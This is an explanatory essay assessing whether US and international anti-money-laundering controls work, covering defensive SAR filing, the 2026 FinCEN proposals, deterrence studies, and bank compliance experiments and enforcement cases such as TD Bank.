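The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey rated about 2.36 million customers as high risk in 2017. The median bank filed a SAR on about 6 percent of its high-risk customers, and police made inquiries about 0.3 percent. Most high-risk customers therefore went through extra checks without the bank finding anything to report.

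Sanctions screening produces even fewer real hits. When the banks checked payments and accounts against US sanctions lists, the median rate of true matches was 0.00004 percent, or one in 2.5 million, according to the Bank Policy Institute. Some banks found no true matches among their customers. A lawful customer who shares a name with somebody on the list may have to wait for a payment while staff check the match.

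Banks must keep SARs secret. In September 2026, however, FinCEN and the federal bank regulators issued a statement that banks may tell customers when a delay or a closed account could be due to suspected fraud, and may ask customers where their money came from. Morrison Foerster notes that the statement didn't change any legal requirement. Many banks had probably been telling customers less than the law allows, since regulators felt the need to issue it.

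The rules on customer checks that FinCEN proposed in November 2026 could also bring more lawful people under suspicion. They would confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work when other risk factors justify it. They would also stop banks from accepting a taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number from a company's owner. An immigrant without a Social Security number who runs an honest business might then struggle to open an account for it. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) advises banks to be careful about collecting this information, since Congress, the states or a later administration may question their reasons. The public can comment on the proposal until January 19, 2027.

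### Why banks report too much

Banks have a reason to file reports mainly to protect themselves, because a bank may have to pay a large fine if it fails to report a launderer but loses only the cost of preparing the report if it files an unnecessary one. People in the industry call this habit defensive filing.

In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts models how fines for failing to report laundering can make a bank's reports less useful. In the model, a bank knows more about its customers' payments than the government does, but it can't be sure which ones are criminal. The government uses the bank's reports to decide what to investigate, and it fines the bank if an unreported payment turns out to be laundering. As the fine rises, the bank reports payments that look less and less suspicious. In the extreme case it reports everything, and the government learns no more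 than if the bank had reported nothing.

More reports can mean fewer criminals caught. Suppose it costs a bank $500 to file a report. If the fine for missing a criminal payment is $5,000, the bank saves money by reporting any payment more than 10 percent likely to be criminal. If the fine is $50,000, that threshold falls to 1 percent.

Now suppose the bank sees 100 payments that are each 50 percent likely to be criminal and 9,900 that are each 2 percent likely. The police have time to investigate 100 reports. With the low fine, the bank reports only the 100 very suspicious payments, and the police find about 50 crimes. With the high fine, it reports all 10,000. These include about 248 criminal payments, but if the police choose 100 reports at random, they find only two or three crimes.

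The example exaggerates the damage because it assumes investigators choose reports at random. A SAR includes a written account of what the bank saw, and police can search these accounts by keyword or sort them with software, but separating weak reports from strong ones still takes work.

Takáts suggests lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report. If fines are too low, though, banks may stop looking for criminals.

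The clearest sign of defensive filing in the United States is that banks send FinCEN CTRs that the law lets them skip. Banks don't have to file CTRs for some customers, such as companies listed on a major stock exchange. But representatives of large and regional banks told GAO that they make little use of these exemptions, because using them takes more time, costs more and carries more legal risk than filing the reports.

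It is much harder to tell how many SARs are defensive, since a bank doesn't record its motives on the form. The 19 banks in the survey closed more than nine in ten alerts, so they weren't filing on every alert to be safe. But a bank can also protect itself by setting its software to flag far too much and then paying staff to close the alerts. The waste then shows up in the compliance budget instead of the number of SARs.

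Banks might file fewer useless SARs if they knew which ones were useless. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* found that FinCEN and police agencies gave feedback to relatively few individual banks, and only irregularly. FinCEN's own study, finished in 2020, found that agencies collected data on the reports' value inconsistently or not at all. Without such data, a bank that cuts back on SARs takes a legal risk and can't be sure it is cutting the right ones.

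### What the 2026 proposal would change

FinCEN proposed rules on April 7, 2026, partly to change these incentives. The rules would separate a bank's duty to set up a compliance program from its duty to run it, according to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026). Regulators would generally act only on "significant or systemic" failures in running the program. Banks would also have to consider FinCEN's national priorities when assessing their risks, and focus on higher-risk customers and activities.

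In Takáts's model, the proposal would work like a lower fine for failing to report a single payment. An analyst could close a doubtful alert with less fear that an examiner would later use it against the bank. But unlike a fee on reports, the proposal doesn't give banks a reason to avoid unnecessary ones. A cautious bank may also keep filing as before, because it can't know in advance what an examiner will call systemic.

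Large fines remain possible too. In August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for willful violations, its largest such penalty against a broker-dealer.

Three federal regulators of banks and credit unions proposed matching rules in April, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. The rules were still proposals in late October, and FinCEN appears not to have issued a final version by early December.

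FinCEN did finish one major change in August 2026, when it permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the federal government. This was a step away from the national ownership database that Judge and Kashyap wanted. Investigators who want to know who owns a company may now have to rely more on what its bank found out.

### Better software

Banks could also reduce false alarms by replacing their traditional software with machine-learning systems. Traditional software uses fixed rules, such as the filter that caught the cousin's deposits. A machine-learning system learns from past cases which combinations of facts tended to lead to a SAR. It might learn that deposits of $9,500 are normal for a busy restaurant but strange for a small car wash.

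Google Cloud, which sells such a system, said in 2023 that the bank HSBC had used it to find two to four times as much suspicious activity while cutting the number of alerts by more than 60 percent. If 4 out of every 100 alerts had led to a SAR before, the new system would raise about 40 alerts instead of 100, and 8 to 16 of them would lead to a SAR. That would be a large improvement, but the figures come from the seller, and they count activity that the bank found suspicious, which may or may not have been criminal.

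In *Detecting Money Laundering Transactions with Machine Learning* (2020), Martin Jullum and colleagues tested a machine learning model on data from DNB, Norway's largest bank. It was better than the bank's existing method at picking out transactions that deserved a closer look. It worked better when the training data included alerts that staff had investigated and closed, as well as reported cases and ordinary transactions.

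A model trained this way learns to predict what the bank would report. If the bank files defensively, the model will learn to recommend defensive reports, and if analysts have always missed a certain kind of launderer, it will learn to classify such customers as innocent. To train a model to find crime, banks would need to know which of their past reports led to convictions, and most American police agencies don't keep track of that.

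## Whether the controls deter crime or make laundering harder

Bank reports help police with crimes that have already happened, but the controls would also have to deter crime to cut it by the roughly 10 percent needed to break even. Defenders argue that the controls make criminal money riskier or more expensive to use, so crime pays less and fewer people take it up.

Ferwerda (2012), in *The Multidisciplinary Economics of Money Laundering*, formalizes this argument. The analysis starts from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model, in which a person commits a crime if the expected gain, after allowing for the chance and severity of punishment, exceeds what they could gain from doing something else. Ferwerda adds a second stage, in which a criminal who wants to spend the money openly also has to launder it. This adds four deterrents: the price of laundering, the chance of getting caught laundering,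 the punishment for it, and the chance that a laundering case exposes the original crime. Increasing any of the four makes the original crime less attractive.

Suppose a fraud would bring in $100,000, and the risk of punishment is as bad for the fraudster as losing $50,000, leaving an expected gain of $50,000. Now suppose laundering the money costs $7,000 and adds a risk of prison as bad as losing another $10,000. The expected gain falls to $33,000. The controls would therefore deter only people who could earn between $33,000 and $50,000 honestly in the same time, and nobody knows how many such people there are.

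Criminals can also skip laundering. A drug dealer can spend unlaundered cash on groceries or more drugs, and if a dollar of it is worth 90 cents to the dealer, the controls can never cost the dealer more than 10 cents on the dollar. In *To Launder or Not to Launder*, Haak (2025) models deterrence around this value of dirty money. Ferwerda mentions that dealers who can't launder their profits may put them back into the drug trade and so increase crime.

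### Preventing crime and moving it

Suppose the bank in the car-wash case starts asking hard questions about cash deposits. The cocaine wholesaler might give up selling cocaine, pay a professional to launder the money, or buy a restaurant and use a different bank. The deposits stop in all three cases, so the bank can't tell from its records which one happened. The controls have prevented a crime only if the wholesaler quits. In the other two cases they have deterred one method of laundering, and if just as much money gets through by another route, the result is displacement.

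Displacing laundering can still do some good. The wholesaler presumably used the car wash because it was the cheapest option, so the next option should cost more, and the extra cost might deter somebody else.

These outcomes are hard to tell apart because nobody measured laundering reliably before the controls existed, and almost every country now has them. FATF and its regional partners assessed 187 jurisdictions in the round of inspections that began in 2004 and 194 in the next. Countries that tightened their rules often changed other things at the same time, such as the number of police. Counts of suspicious reports or laundering cases rise both when criminals launder more and when officials look harder.

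Researchers have had to use substitutes. Each is useful only if it would look different depending on whether the controls worked:

| Measure | If the controls deter crime | If criminals just change methods |
|---|---|---|
| Launderers' fees | High, and rising when rules tighten | Little lasting change |
| Bank deposits in drug-trafficking areas | Fall, along with trafficking | Fall, while trafficking continues |
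| Front companies in less-watched places | Little change | Rise |
| Street price of drugs | Rises | Little change |
| Laundering cases | Could rise or fall | Could rise or fall |

Laundering cases are the easiest of these to count, and they are no help in choosing between the two explanations.

### What launderers charge

The fee that professional launderers charge is the most direct measure of whether laundering has become harder. When banks are stricter, launderers have to spend more on front companies and false papers, and they will charge customers more to cover that expense and the risk of prison.

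*Name Your Price* (Nazzari and Favarin, 2026) compiles fees from large laundering cases in the United States. The median fee was 26 percent for the proceeds of cybercrime and 7 percent each for those of drug trafficking and fraud.

A laundering fee of 26 percent is a serious cost for cybercriminals, but bank checks may not be the reason it is so high. Cybercriminals may have fewer launderers to choose from. Bank checks could explain the fee if they work well against cybercrime, because its victims tend to complain quickly, while the money is still in an account. But fraud victims complain too, and launderers charged fraudsters only 7 percent.

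The figure for drugs gives a rough estimate of how much the controls could reduce drug sales. If the whole 7 percent fee exists because of the controls, dealers launder everything they earn, and they pass the cost on to their customers, drug prices are about 7.5 percent higher than they would be without the controls. If a 10 percent rise in price makes people buy 5 percent less, sales are about 4 percent lower, which is less than half of the break-even reduction. The first two assumptions overstate the effect, since launderers would charge something even without the controls and dealers spend much of their cash without laundering it. Convictions could reduce the drug trade further.

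These fees come from cases prosecutors found, and launderers who got caught may not have charged typical prices. People who launder their own money pay no fee, though they spend time and take risks doing it. A newcomer to crime who doesn't know any launderers may face a much higher price, or give up, and would never appear in a court record.

Knowing how launderers' fees changed when the rules did would also help show whether controls made laundering harder. Nazzari and Reuter's review found no evidence that laundering costs rose, but the older prices are mostly anecdotes, so costs may still have risen. An earlier review, Levi and Reuter's *Money Laundering* (2006), concluded that the available data "weakly suggest" the system had not had major effects in suppressing crime.

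Laundering fees can also fall for reasons that have little to do with banks. Chinese underground bankers buy dollars from drug dealers and sell them to Chinese citizens who want more foreign currency than their government allows. Because those buyers pay well, the bankers can charge the dealers very little. The fee therefore depends on China's currency rules as well as on how carefully American banks check their customers.

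### Comparing countries

If the controls work, countries with stricter ones should have less crime, other things being equal. Ferwerda tested this on 17 rich countries. Two researchers read the official evaluation of each country's controls and scored the country from 0 to 5 on each of FATF's 40 recommendations. Ferwerda grouped the scores into four areas and compared them with the number of crimes police recorded per 100,000 people, after adjusting for income, corruption, the type of legal system and a measure of enforcement.

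International cooperation was the only area with a clear link to crime. Each extra point was associated with 511 fewer recorded crimes per 100,000 people. The duties of private firms matter most to the case for deputization, and each extra point in that area was associated with 10 more crimes per 100,000 people, a result that chance could easily explain.

This is only weak evidence against bank checks. Within the margin of error, a ten-point improvement in the score for private firms' duties could have gone with anything from about 760 fewer crimes per 100,000 people to about 960 more. Ferwerda also had only one set of policy scores per country, so even with several years of crime data, the test compared just 17 sets of policies.

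Another problem is that the crime figures cover 1995 to 2000, while the evaluations date from 2002 to 2006. Rules tightened in 2001 can't have reduced crime in 1998. The comparison makes sense only if the countries that were strict in the later period had also been strict earlier.

Police records are also a doubtful measure of crime. In Ferwerda's results, countries that controlled corruption better had many more recorded crimes, probably because people in well-run countries report more crime to the police. The total also counts a bicycle theft the same as a large cocaine shipment.

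Other research favors the controls. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) reports that Alberto Chong and Florencio López-de-Silanes (2015) found less laundering in countries with stricter laundering rules. But such comparisons rely on estimates of laundering in each country, which are even less reliable than crime figures. Fracassi and colleagues also point out that rich countries tend to have both less crime and more money to spend on compliance. The correlation could therefore exist even if the controls did nothing.

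### When the rules suddenly change

When the rules change suddenly, researchers can compare the periods before and after the change, and compare places it affected heavily with places it barely affected.

Colombia introduced the SARLAFT system in 2008 to keep drug money out of its banks. In *Drug money and bank lending*, Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams (2026) used it to study how such rules affect banks and credit. In an earlier version of the work, they reported that bank deposits fell in municipalities with a lot of drug trafficking. This is some of the best evidence that controls can make a particular method of laundering less attractive, because deposits fell where one would expect drug money to be.

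The fall in deposits doesn't show that anyone trafficked less cocaine. Traffickers may have kept their cash or sent it abroad, and some of the missing deposits may have belonged to honest people whom the banks no longer wanted as customers. The fall also hurt businesses that had nothing to do with drugs, because banks with fewer deposits lent them less.

Stricter controls in one country can move laundering to another. The economists Fabrizio Colella, Keith Maskus and Alessandro Peri studied American counties linked through offshore accounts to Caribbean tax havens, which tightened their rules in 2009. They found that the new rules reduced the offshore links but increased laundering inside the United States, according to Università della Svizzera italiana's *Money laundering* (2025).

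RFBerlin's *When Offshore Money Comes Home* uses indirect evidence because the researchers couldn't observe the laundering itself. The number of businesses in the exposed counties rose just after the reform, especially in real estate and cash-intensive trades. The new firms had few employees and unusually high revenue per employee, as front companies often do. Cash purchases of property also became more common. The paper estimates that there were about 47,000 extra businesses worth $14 billion in total, or roughly $300,000 each.

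Some of those businesses may have been genuine, since a tax evader who closed an offshore account might have brought the money home and opened a real restaurant. But the effects were strongest in counties involved in drug trafficking, which suggests that much of the money came from drugs. In an account by the University of Colorado Boulder (2026), Peri explains the variety of businesses by saying that a launderer who bought every restaurant in Boulder would attract an audit, while one who bought a few restaurants, florists and car dealerships probably would not.

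The $14 billion doesn't measure what share of the offshore money moved. That share is the increase in laundering elsewhere divided by the fall in laundering through the havens. If laundering through the havens fell by $10 billion a year and laundering in the United States rose by $7 billion, then 70 percent moved there, and the other $3 billion went somewhere else or disappeared. The value of the new businesses can't be used as the increase in laundering, because a car wash worth $300,000 could launder much more or much less than that in a year. The study is good evidence that displacement happens, but it can't show that all the money moved.

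Customers can also avoid checks without switching channels. Nershi (2024), in *How Strong are AML Regulations in Practice*, analyzed transactions from more than 60 cryptocurrency exchanges and found signs that people adjusted their behavior to escape screening. The cousin in the car-wash case did the same with deposits of $9,500. A check can then look effective because fewer customers trigger it, even though the same money still moves.

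### What happens to crime after FATF inspects a country

The Colombian and Caribbean studies measured deposits and businesses, while Fracassi and colleagues used FATF's inspection schedule to study crime itself. FATF sets the order of inspections at the start of each round, mostly following the previous round's order. Countries improve their rules mainly in the three years after an inspection, when their average score rises by 0.34 to 0.44 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.07 points over the seven years or so until the next one. Inspections therefore lead countries to tighten their rules at times that have little to do with their crime rates.

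The researchers matched each inspected country with five others that had similar income, population and earlier scores but were not inspected around the same time. They followed both groups from two years before the inspection to four years after it.

Detected cases of money laundering rose by 31 percent in the inspected countries relative to the others. The researchers found no clear change in corruption, bribery, fraud, human trafficking, drug prices or drug deaths.

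Laundering cases could have risen because governments took the rules more seriously or because officials opened cases to impress the inspectors. The rise suggests that enforcement responds to pressure, but it does not show whether criminals were deterred.

The study found no effect on crime, but for most crimes this is weak evidence against deterrence, because the study could have detected only a very large effect. Going by the published margins of error, corruption cases could have fallen by about 30 percent or risen by about 20 percent. The estimate for fraud was more precise and rules out a fall of more than 1 or 2 percent in cases. But the study counted cases that the authorities recorded, so if an inspection made police better at finding fraud, the count could rise even if fraud itself fell.

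Drug prices avoid that problem, since better policing doesn't change how a price gets recorded. After an inspection, heroin prices were about 9 percent higher and cocaine prices about 2 percent higher. Higher costs for dealers would be expected to raise prices, but both differences are well within the range of chance, and the price data cover only Western Europe.

The most precise result was for new cases of drug-use disorders, where a fall of more than about 2 percent looks unlikely. But health researchers estimate these figures by filling gaps in the data, which can hide a sudden change.

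An inspection also adds little to the controls a country already has. In the latest round, average scores for laws and rules rose by 0.34 points to 3.19, on a scale that starts at 1, so the increase was about 15 percent of the distance from 1 to the new average. If the whole system reduced crime by 10 percent, enough to break even, and every point on the scale contributed equally, one inspection would reduce crime by about 1.5 percent. The margin of error for fraud was much larger than that, at about 12 percentage points in either direction.

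Crime that crosses borders could also distort the comparison. If criminals moved from the inspected countries to the others, the study would overstate how much the rules reduced crime. If stricter rules in one country hurt a drug network that operated in several, crime would fall in both groups and the study would understate the reduction.

The researchers did find effects on legal business. Trade fell by 3.7 percent after an inspection, while foreign investment rose by 8.1 percent. Lost trade is another cost that compliance budgets leave out. But the new rules may not have caused the whole decline, because trade in the inspected countries had already changed by about as much relative to the others in the two years before the inspection.

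### A market in the laboratory

An experiment can avoid many of these problems, because researchers know what would have happened without the controls. In *The relative effectiveness of law enforcement policies aimed at reducing illegal trade*, Jones Ritten, Bastian and Phillips (2021) had 288 people trade an unnamed product for real money. In each session, four sellers decided how many units to make and then bargained with four buyers. The researchers didn't mention crime, in case the word changed how people behaved.

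Some sessions had no seizures. In others, the sellers, the buyers or both risked losing 20 percent of their profits when they exchanged their tokens for dollars, a step that stood in for laundering. In the remaining sessions, each unit had a 20 percent chance of being seized, either when the seller made it or when the buyer and seller agreed on a sale.

Seizing profits had little effect on trade. People traded about 14.7 units per period with no seizures, 15.0 when sellers' profits could be seized, 13.6 when buyers' profits could be, and 15.9 when both could be. Seizing goods at the point of sale cut trade to 10.0 units, nearly 32 percent less than with no seizures.

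Economic theory predicts much of this. Suppose a seller makes a unit for 70 tokens and sells it for 80. If the seller loses a fifth of the profit, 8 of the 10 tokens remain, so the sale is still worth making. But if the seller has a one in five chance of losing the unit, the expected revenue is only 64 tokens, which is less than the unit cost to make, so the seller does better not to make it.

The 32 percent drop exaggerates the deterrent effect because it counts only trades that were not seized. Seizing a fifth of 14.7 units would leave 11.7 even if nobody changed their behavior, so seizures account for about 3 of the 4.7 missing units. Sellers also responded to the risk by making 22 percent fewer units than they did without seizures.

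The result on profits is weaker evidence about real laundering controls than it seems. Participants had no other way to earn money during the session, so a smaller profit was still better than none. Real criminals can sometimes take a job instead, and in Ferwerda's model the controls deter crime by leading some of them to do so. The experiment also left out the cost of laundering money and the risk of prison. It therefore tested a tax on criminal profits in a market that nobody could leave, and would have found little effect even if laundering controls deterred many people in real life.

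Jones Ritten and colleagues suggest that a dollar spent on seizing goods at the point of sale probably deters more crime than a dollar spent on fighting laundering. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they set the seizure rate at 20 percent for each stage without considering what reaching that rate would cost. Authorities seize far less than 20 percent of criminal money, so the experiment also gives no reason to think that today's seizures reduce crime by shrinking profits.

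### Whether missing evidence counts against the system

Defenders of the controls can reply that a lack of evidence for an effect does not mean there is none. Fracassi and colleagues make this point about their own results and add that criminals may take more than four years to adapt to new rules.

The strength of this reply depends on how likely the study was to detect a real effect. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the controls reduce crime enough to be worthwhile, and a study then finds no effect. If the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting such an effect and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, that person should lower their estimate to about 17 percent. If it had only a 10 percent chance of detecting the effect, their estimate should barely change, falling to 49 percent.

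Most of the crime studies are much closer to the second case. Ferwerda's covered only 17 countries, and Fracassi and colleagues were looking for a change of perhaps 1.5 percent in very noisy figures. Their results are weak evidence either way.

The reply is weaker against the evidence on prices. If controls made drug money very hard to use, launderers should be charging drug dealers much more than 7 percent. The controls therefore seem unlikely to deter much drug dealing by raising the cost of laundering, although a small effect is quite possible. A larger effect is easier to believe for cybercrime, where the fee is 26 percent.

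The reply also gives no support for Judge and Kashyap's certainty that the system deters crime. Someone must have given up a crime because the money would be too hard to use, but no study has shown that the system deters enough people to justify its cost.

### A study that would tell more

The United States could run a much better test with powers it already uses. FinCEN has lowered the cash-reporting threshold in parts of Texas and New Mexico, presumably because it was worried about those areas, so comparing them with the rest of the country would be misleading. Next time, it could list areas that all seem to need the lower threshold and apply it in half of them, chosen by lottery. Any later difference between the two halves would then be due to the lower threshold or to chance.

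Researchers should decide in advance what to measure. Undercover officers and informants already deal with launderers, so they could record the fee, the delay and the largest sum each launderer will accept. They could also record the price and purity of the drugs they buy. For fraud, surveys of victims would be better than police records, which depend on how hard the police are looking.

The study would also have to look for displacement, so the chosen areas should be far enough apart that each has its own surrounding neighbors. If fees and drug prices rose in the chosen areas while nothing changed in the neighboring ones, the rule would probably be making crime less profitable. If fees stayed the same and small cash businesses with few employees started appearing in the neighboring areas, the money would probably just be moving there.

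Smaller effects take more areas to detect. If the yearly change in drug prices typically varies by 30 percentage points from one area to another, a study would need about 140 areas in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent difference, and about 570 to detect a 5 percent difference. Detecting a 1.5 percent difference would take over 6,000 areas in each group, more than the number of American counties, so even a well-designed trial could miss a small effect of one extra rule.

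FinCEN could also run the trial in the other direction, by raising the $10,000 threshold for banks in some areas before raising it everywhere. Banks in those areas would save money from the start, and the government would learn whether laundering got cheaper.

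## Whether banks and other firms carry out the checks

If the controls deter little crime, the problem could be the rules or the firms that are supposed to follow them. FATF mostly blames the firms and their supervisors, and it gives nearly every country a failing grade on what private firms do. Researchers have tested the firms more directly by asking banks to open accounts, tracking what banks report after an inspection, and examining millions of cryptocurrency trades.

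### Why a bank might not look

The bank in the car-wash case earns fees from the cousin's account and loses them if it finds a reason to close it. Suppose the account brings in $2,000 a year and a proper investigation costs $1,000. If stopping the wholesaler would spare other people $200,000 of harm, the investigation is well worth doing, but the bank receives none of that benefit. Investigating and closing the account would cost it $3,000, so it does better by not looking unless it expects to lose at least that much in fines. If the fine is $100,000, there must be at least a 3 percent chance that regulators will notice.

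Fear of fines also makes banks file too many reports, but a bank that does this can still fail to ask good customers hard questions. Reports are fairly cheap to file, and regulators can count them. A hard question may lose the bank the account, and regulators can't easily tell when a bank hasn't asked one.

Bank employees face a similar conflict. According to *Behavioral Institutionalism*, by the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), bankers who bring in lucrative customers get bonuses and promotions, while a major scandal can get a whole compliance department sacked. In a 2011 survey cited in the same work, Britain's financial regulator found that more than half of the banks had failed to do the required extra checks on high-risk customers. Some banks explained that these customers were "very nice" or came from a respectable family.

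### Posing as customers

The same three researchers had earlier tested firms that set up companies for clients. A shell company has no real business but can hold a bank account, so a criminal who secretly owns one can move money in its name. For *Global Shell Games*, they sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries to test whether the firms would ask for identity documents, as international rules require. They posed as both low-risk and high-risk customers, including would-be money launderers and corrupt officials, according to *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014). In *How Strong Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations in Practice?* (2020), the political scientist Karen Nershi cites the work as evidence that lapses were widespread, including in rich countries, and that firms paid little attention to risk.

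To test banks, the researchers legally set up companies around the world and emailed about 5,000 banks three times each. They asked what an account would cost, how long it would take to open, and which documents the bank would need. They used their real names and gave true information, but didn't say the emails were part of a study.

International rules tell banks to judge a company partly by where it is registered. The researchers therefore used Australia and New Zealand as the low-risk comparison, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh to suggest corruption, the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles to suggest tax evasion, and Pakistan to suggest terrorist financing. They also randomly varied the wording. Some emails mentioned the penalties for breaking the rules, and others said that the owner wanted secrecy and would not reveal his identity. The company's stated business was worth $500,000,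 $3 million or $30 million over five years.

Banks answered 3,532 of the 15,563 emails, or 22.7 percent. The researchers counted a bank as following the rules if it offered an account but required identification from the company's real owner. In about a third of the replies requesting identity documents, the bank did not say that the documents had to be the owner's. The applicant is often a stand-in. In the car-wash case, the cousin could send a genuine passport and the bank would learn nothing about the wholesaler.

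Banks did not noticeably tighten their checks for riskier customers. They were more likely to refuse or ignore the Pakistani companies and the emails that demanded secrecy, but most other differences in risk had little or no effect on what banks asked for. The 116 scholars surveyed beforehand had predicted many more and much larger differences.

The researchers' later descriptions are slightly milder. *Banking bad?* (2024) reports that banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies. The summary published with the article's replication data describes banks as "moderately responsive to risk" but says the effects were small.

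Some of the banks that did not reply may have been screening out risky customers. This probably explains only a small part of the non-response, because about 75 percent of banks had also ignored a harmless question the researchers sent before the experiment.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers measured only whether a bank asked for the owner's identity, which it should do for every company. If a bank asked everyone for the owner's passport, but asked only the Pakistani company where its money came from, the results would make it look as if the bank ignored risk. Banks might also have asked for more once somebody formally applied. The experiment is therefore better evidence that many banks get the basic check wrong than that they never check risky customers more closely.

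It also gives little support to the idea that banks skip checks out of greed. Greedy banks should have been keener on the company with $30 million in business than on the one with $500,000, but the amount made no significant difference. The researchers think banks follow habits and standard procedures. However, $30 million over five years is only $6 million a year, which may be too little to tempt a large bank to bend the rules.

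### What happens after an inspection

If banks neglect checks out of habit, an inspection might change that. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) covers 736 banks in Italy in 2012 and 2013, 325 of which were inspected. It compares the suspicious transaction reports each inspected bank filed in the quarter before the inspection and the quarter after it with those of similar banks that were not inspected.

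Inspected banks filed about 3.6 more suspicious transaction reports per quarter than they otherwise would have. The researchers describe this as an 18 percent increase, based on an average of about 20 reports a quarter. But a few very large banks raise that average, and the median bank filed only two. In a separate estimate, banks that handled less money than the median filed about two more reports after an inspection, while larger ones filed almost eight more.

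The extra reports seem to have been about as useful as the old ones. Italy's financial intelligence unit, which rates the risk of every report, rated roughly half of the extra ones as high-risk, the same share as before. If banks had simply been reporting anything doubtful to protect themselves, that share should have fallen. This suggests that banks had previously missed, or chosen not to report, activity that was just as suspicious as what they reported.

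After an inspection, the banks filed 17 percent more reports that they rated high-risk but only 7 percent more that they rated low-risk. The intelligence unit's ratings don't show the same shift toward high-risk reports. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have become better at spotting risk, or may have wanted to give that impression.

Nearly all of the increase in reports came from banks that the authorities took action against after an inspection. The authorities did so after 192 inspections, with measures ranging from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine. When they took no action, the number of reports barely changed.

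The Italian study is the best evidence that supervision can improve what banks do, but it has several weaknesses. Supervisors chose which banks to inspect and may have picked ones whose reporting was about to change for other reasons. The researchers matched banks by size, region and past reporting, which reduces this problem but can't remove it. The main estimate covers only one quarter after the inspection, so the effect could have faded within a year. The researchers also worked for the two authorities that carried out the inspections. A high risk rating is a judgment about a report, so it doesn't show that anyone went to prison.

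### Staying under the limit at crypto exchanges

Many cryptocurrency exchanges publish every trade, which makes it possible to see how a whole industry responds to a new rule. In 2019 FATF said that exchanges should screen customers who make transactions of at least $1,000 or €1,000, and should look for other signs of risk and act on them. Member countries agreed to implement this within a year.

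Nershi (2025), in *How strong are international standards in practice?*, analyzed trades on 22 exchanges from July 1 to September 3, 2020. If customers were avoiding the screening, unusually many trades should fall just below $1,000. To estimate the normal number, Nershi fitted a smooth curve to the numbers of trades between $750 and $1,250, leaving out the range from $900 to $1,000. The excess is the actual number of trades in that range minus the number the curve predicts.

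Exchanges that screened only above the threshold had a clear excess of trades in most of the currencies tested. Nershi describes this as between two and eight times as many trades as expected, but the published formula divides the excess by the expected number of trades in a single $10 band, and the range contains ten such bands. Over the whole range, the excess was roughly 20 to 80 percent, which is still far too large to be chance.

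Two comparisons make it likely that customers were responding to the rule. Exchanges in the United States and Australia, which had to screen everyone, had no excess of trades just below $1,000, and neither did unregulated exchanges, which didn't have to screen anyone. When the British Virgin Islands introduced the threshold during the study, trades just below it became more common at exchanges there but not at unregulated exchanges.

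Many exchanges must have been screening larger trades, because customers would otherwise have had no reason to stay under $1,000. But the excess of trades under that threshold persisted, even though splitting up transactions is an old trick that American banks already had software to catch. In the 2020 draft, Nershi argues that exchanges did what a regulator could easily verify from their records and neglected the vaguer duty to look for risk.

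That explanation is plausible, but the trades can't prove it. An exchange might have noticed a customer who kept trading at $950 and reported them without stopping the trades. The rules were new in the summer of 2020, so exchanges may have needed more time to comply. Some customers may have wanted privacy without having anything criminal to hide.

### TD Bank's program on paper

A bank can have all the paperwork a regulator expects and still fail to monitor its customers' transactions. It can write a policy, appoint a compliance officer, train its staff and buy monitoring software, and then let most payments bypass the software. An examiner who checks only whether each part of the program exists would find nothing wrong.

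TD Bank is the largest recent American example of a program that was adequate on paper but not in practice. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to felony charges of conspiracy to launder money, according to The Regulatory Review. The Justice Department said the bank had failed to monitor $18.3 trillion in transactions over ten years and had helped criminal organizations launder hundreds of millions of dollars.

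TD failed to monitor $18.3 trillion in payments, nearly all of which were probably lawful. Even if criminals had laundered $1 billion, that would be less than 0.01 percent of the total. This helps explain how such a large gap could last so long, since very few of the unmonitored payments would have caused a visible problem.

TD faced more than $3 billion in penalties, or about $300 million for each of the ten years, and regulators limited how large it could grow. If a bank thought it had a one in three chance of being caught, it would expect to lose $100 million a year, so neglecting the checks would save it money overall if it cut spending by more than that. TD's managers may not have made this calculation. But even a record penalty can be too small to deter a bank that expects not to be caught, or managers who make the savings and expect to leave before the bank is penalized.

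### What the fines show

According to Global Anticorruption Blog, Nazzari and Reuter found that virtually every large bank in the United States and Western Europe has, like TD, paid fines for money laundering violations, often in the billions of dollars.

Fines can rise just because officials are looking harder, and a bank with tens of millions of customers will make some mistakes however hard it tries. But Nazzari and Reuter say that these fines were not for isolated violations or errors by poorly supervised junior staff, and that in many cases the board of directors was involved.

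Policymakers expected banks to obey the rules to protect their reputations. Nazzari and Reuter's review of the research suggests that investors don't punish banks much for breaking the rules. Large fines had little effect on share prices, and any effect was positive.

The fines may still cost shareholders money. Investors often know about an investigation long before it ends, so the share price may fall before the fine is announced. If they expect a fine of $4 billion and the bank settles for $3 billion, the price should rise that day, even though the bank is $3 billion poorer. To measure the whole cost, researchers would have to track the share price from the first news of the investigation.

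### Better supervision or a limit of deputization

One explanation is that governments have supervised firms too weakly. Italian banks filed more reports after the authorities took action against them, and the additional reports were about as good as the earlier ones. In the email experiment, firms that set up companies were less likely to break the identification rule when the email mentioned it, so some of them may not have known the rule. Where crypto exchanges had to screen every customer, customers stopped gaining anything from small trades, which suggests that a simpler rule can remove a problem that firms were failing to handle on their own.

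The other explanation is that these failures are to be expected when a government orders firms to investigate their own paying customers. Major banks have kept breaking the rules despite decades of supervision and billions of dollars in fines. Fines can offset the conflict of interest only if regulators find out what a bank failed to do, which requires them to repeat some of the bank's work. In Italy, the authorities inspected 44 percent of the banks in the sample within two years. If a government has to inspect that many banks, it saves less by having banks do the checks than it first appears.

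The studies best fit a narrower version of the second explanation, in which firms tend to carry out duties that outsiders can easily check, such as screening a customer at $1,000, and do worse when they have to judge who is dangerous. The Italian results are an important exception, since deciding what to report takes judgment and the quality of the reports did not fall. So supervision can improve judgment too, at least for a few months, but nobody has shown that a country can sustain the improvement.

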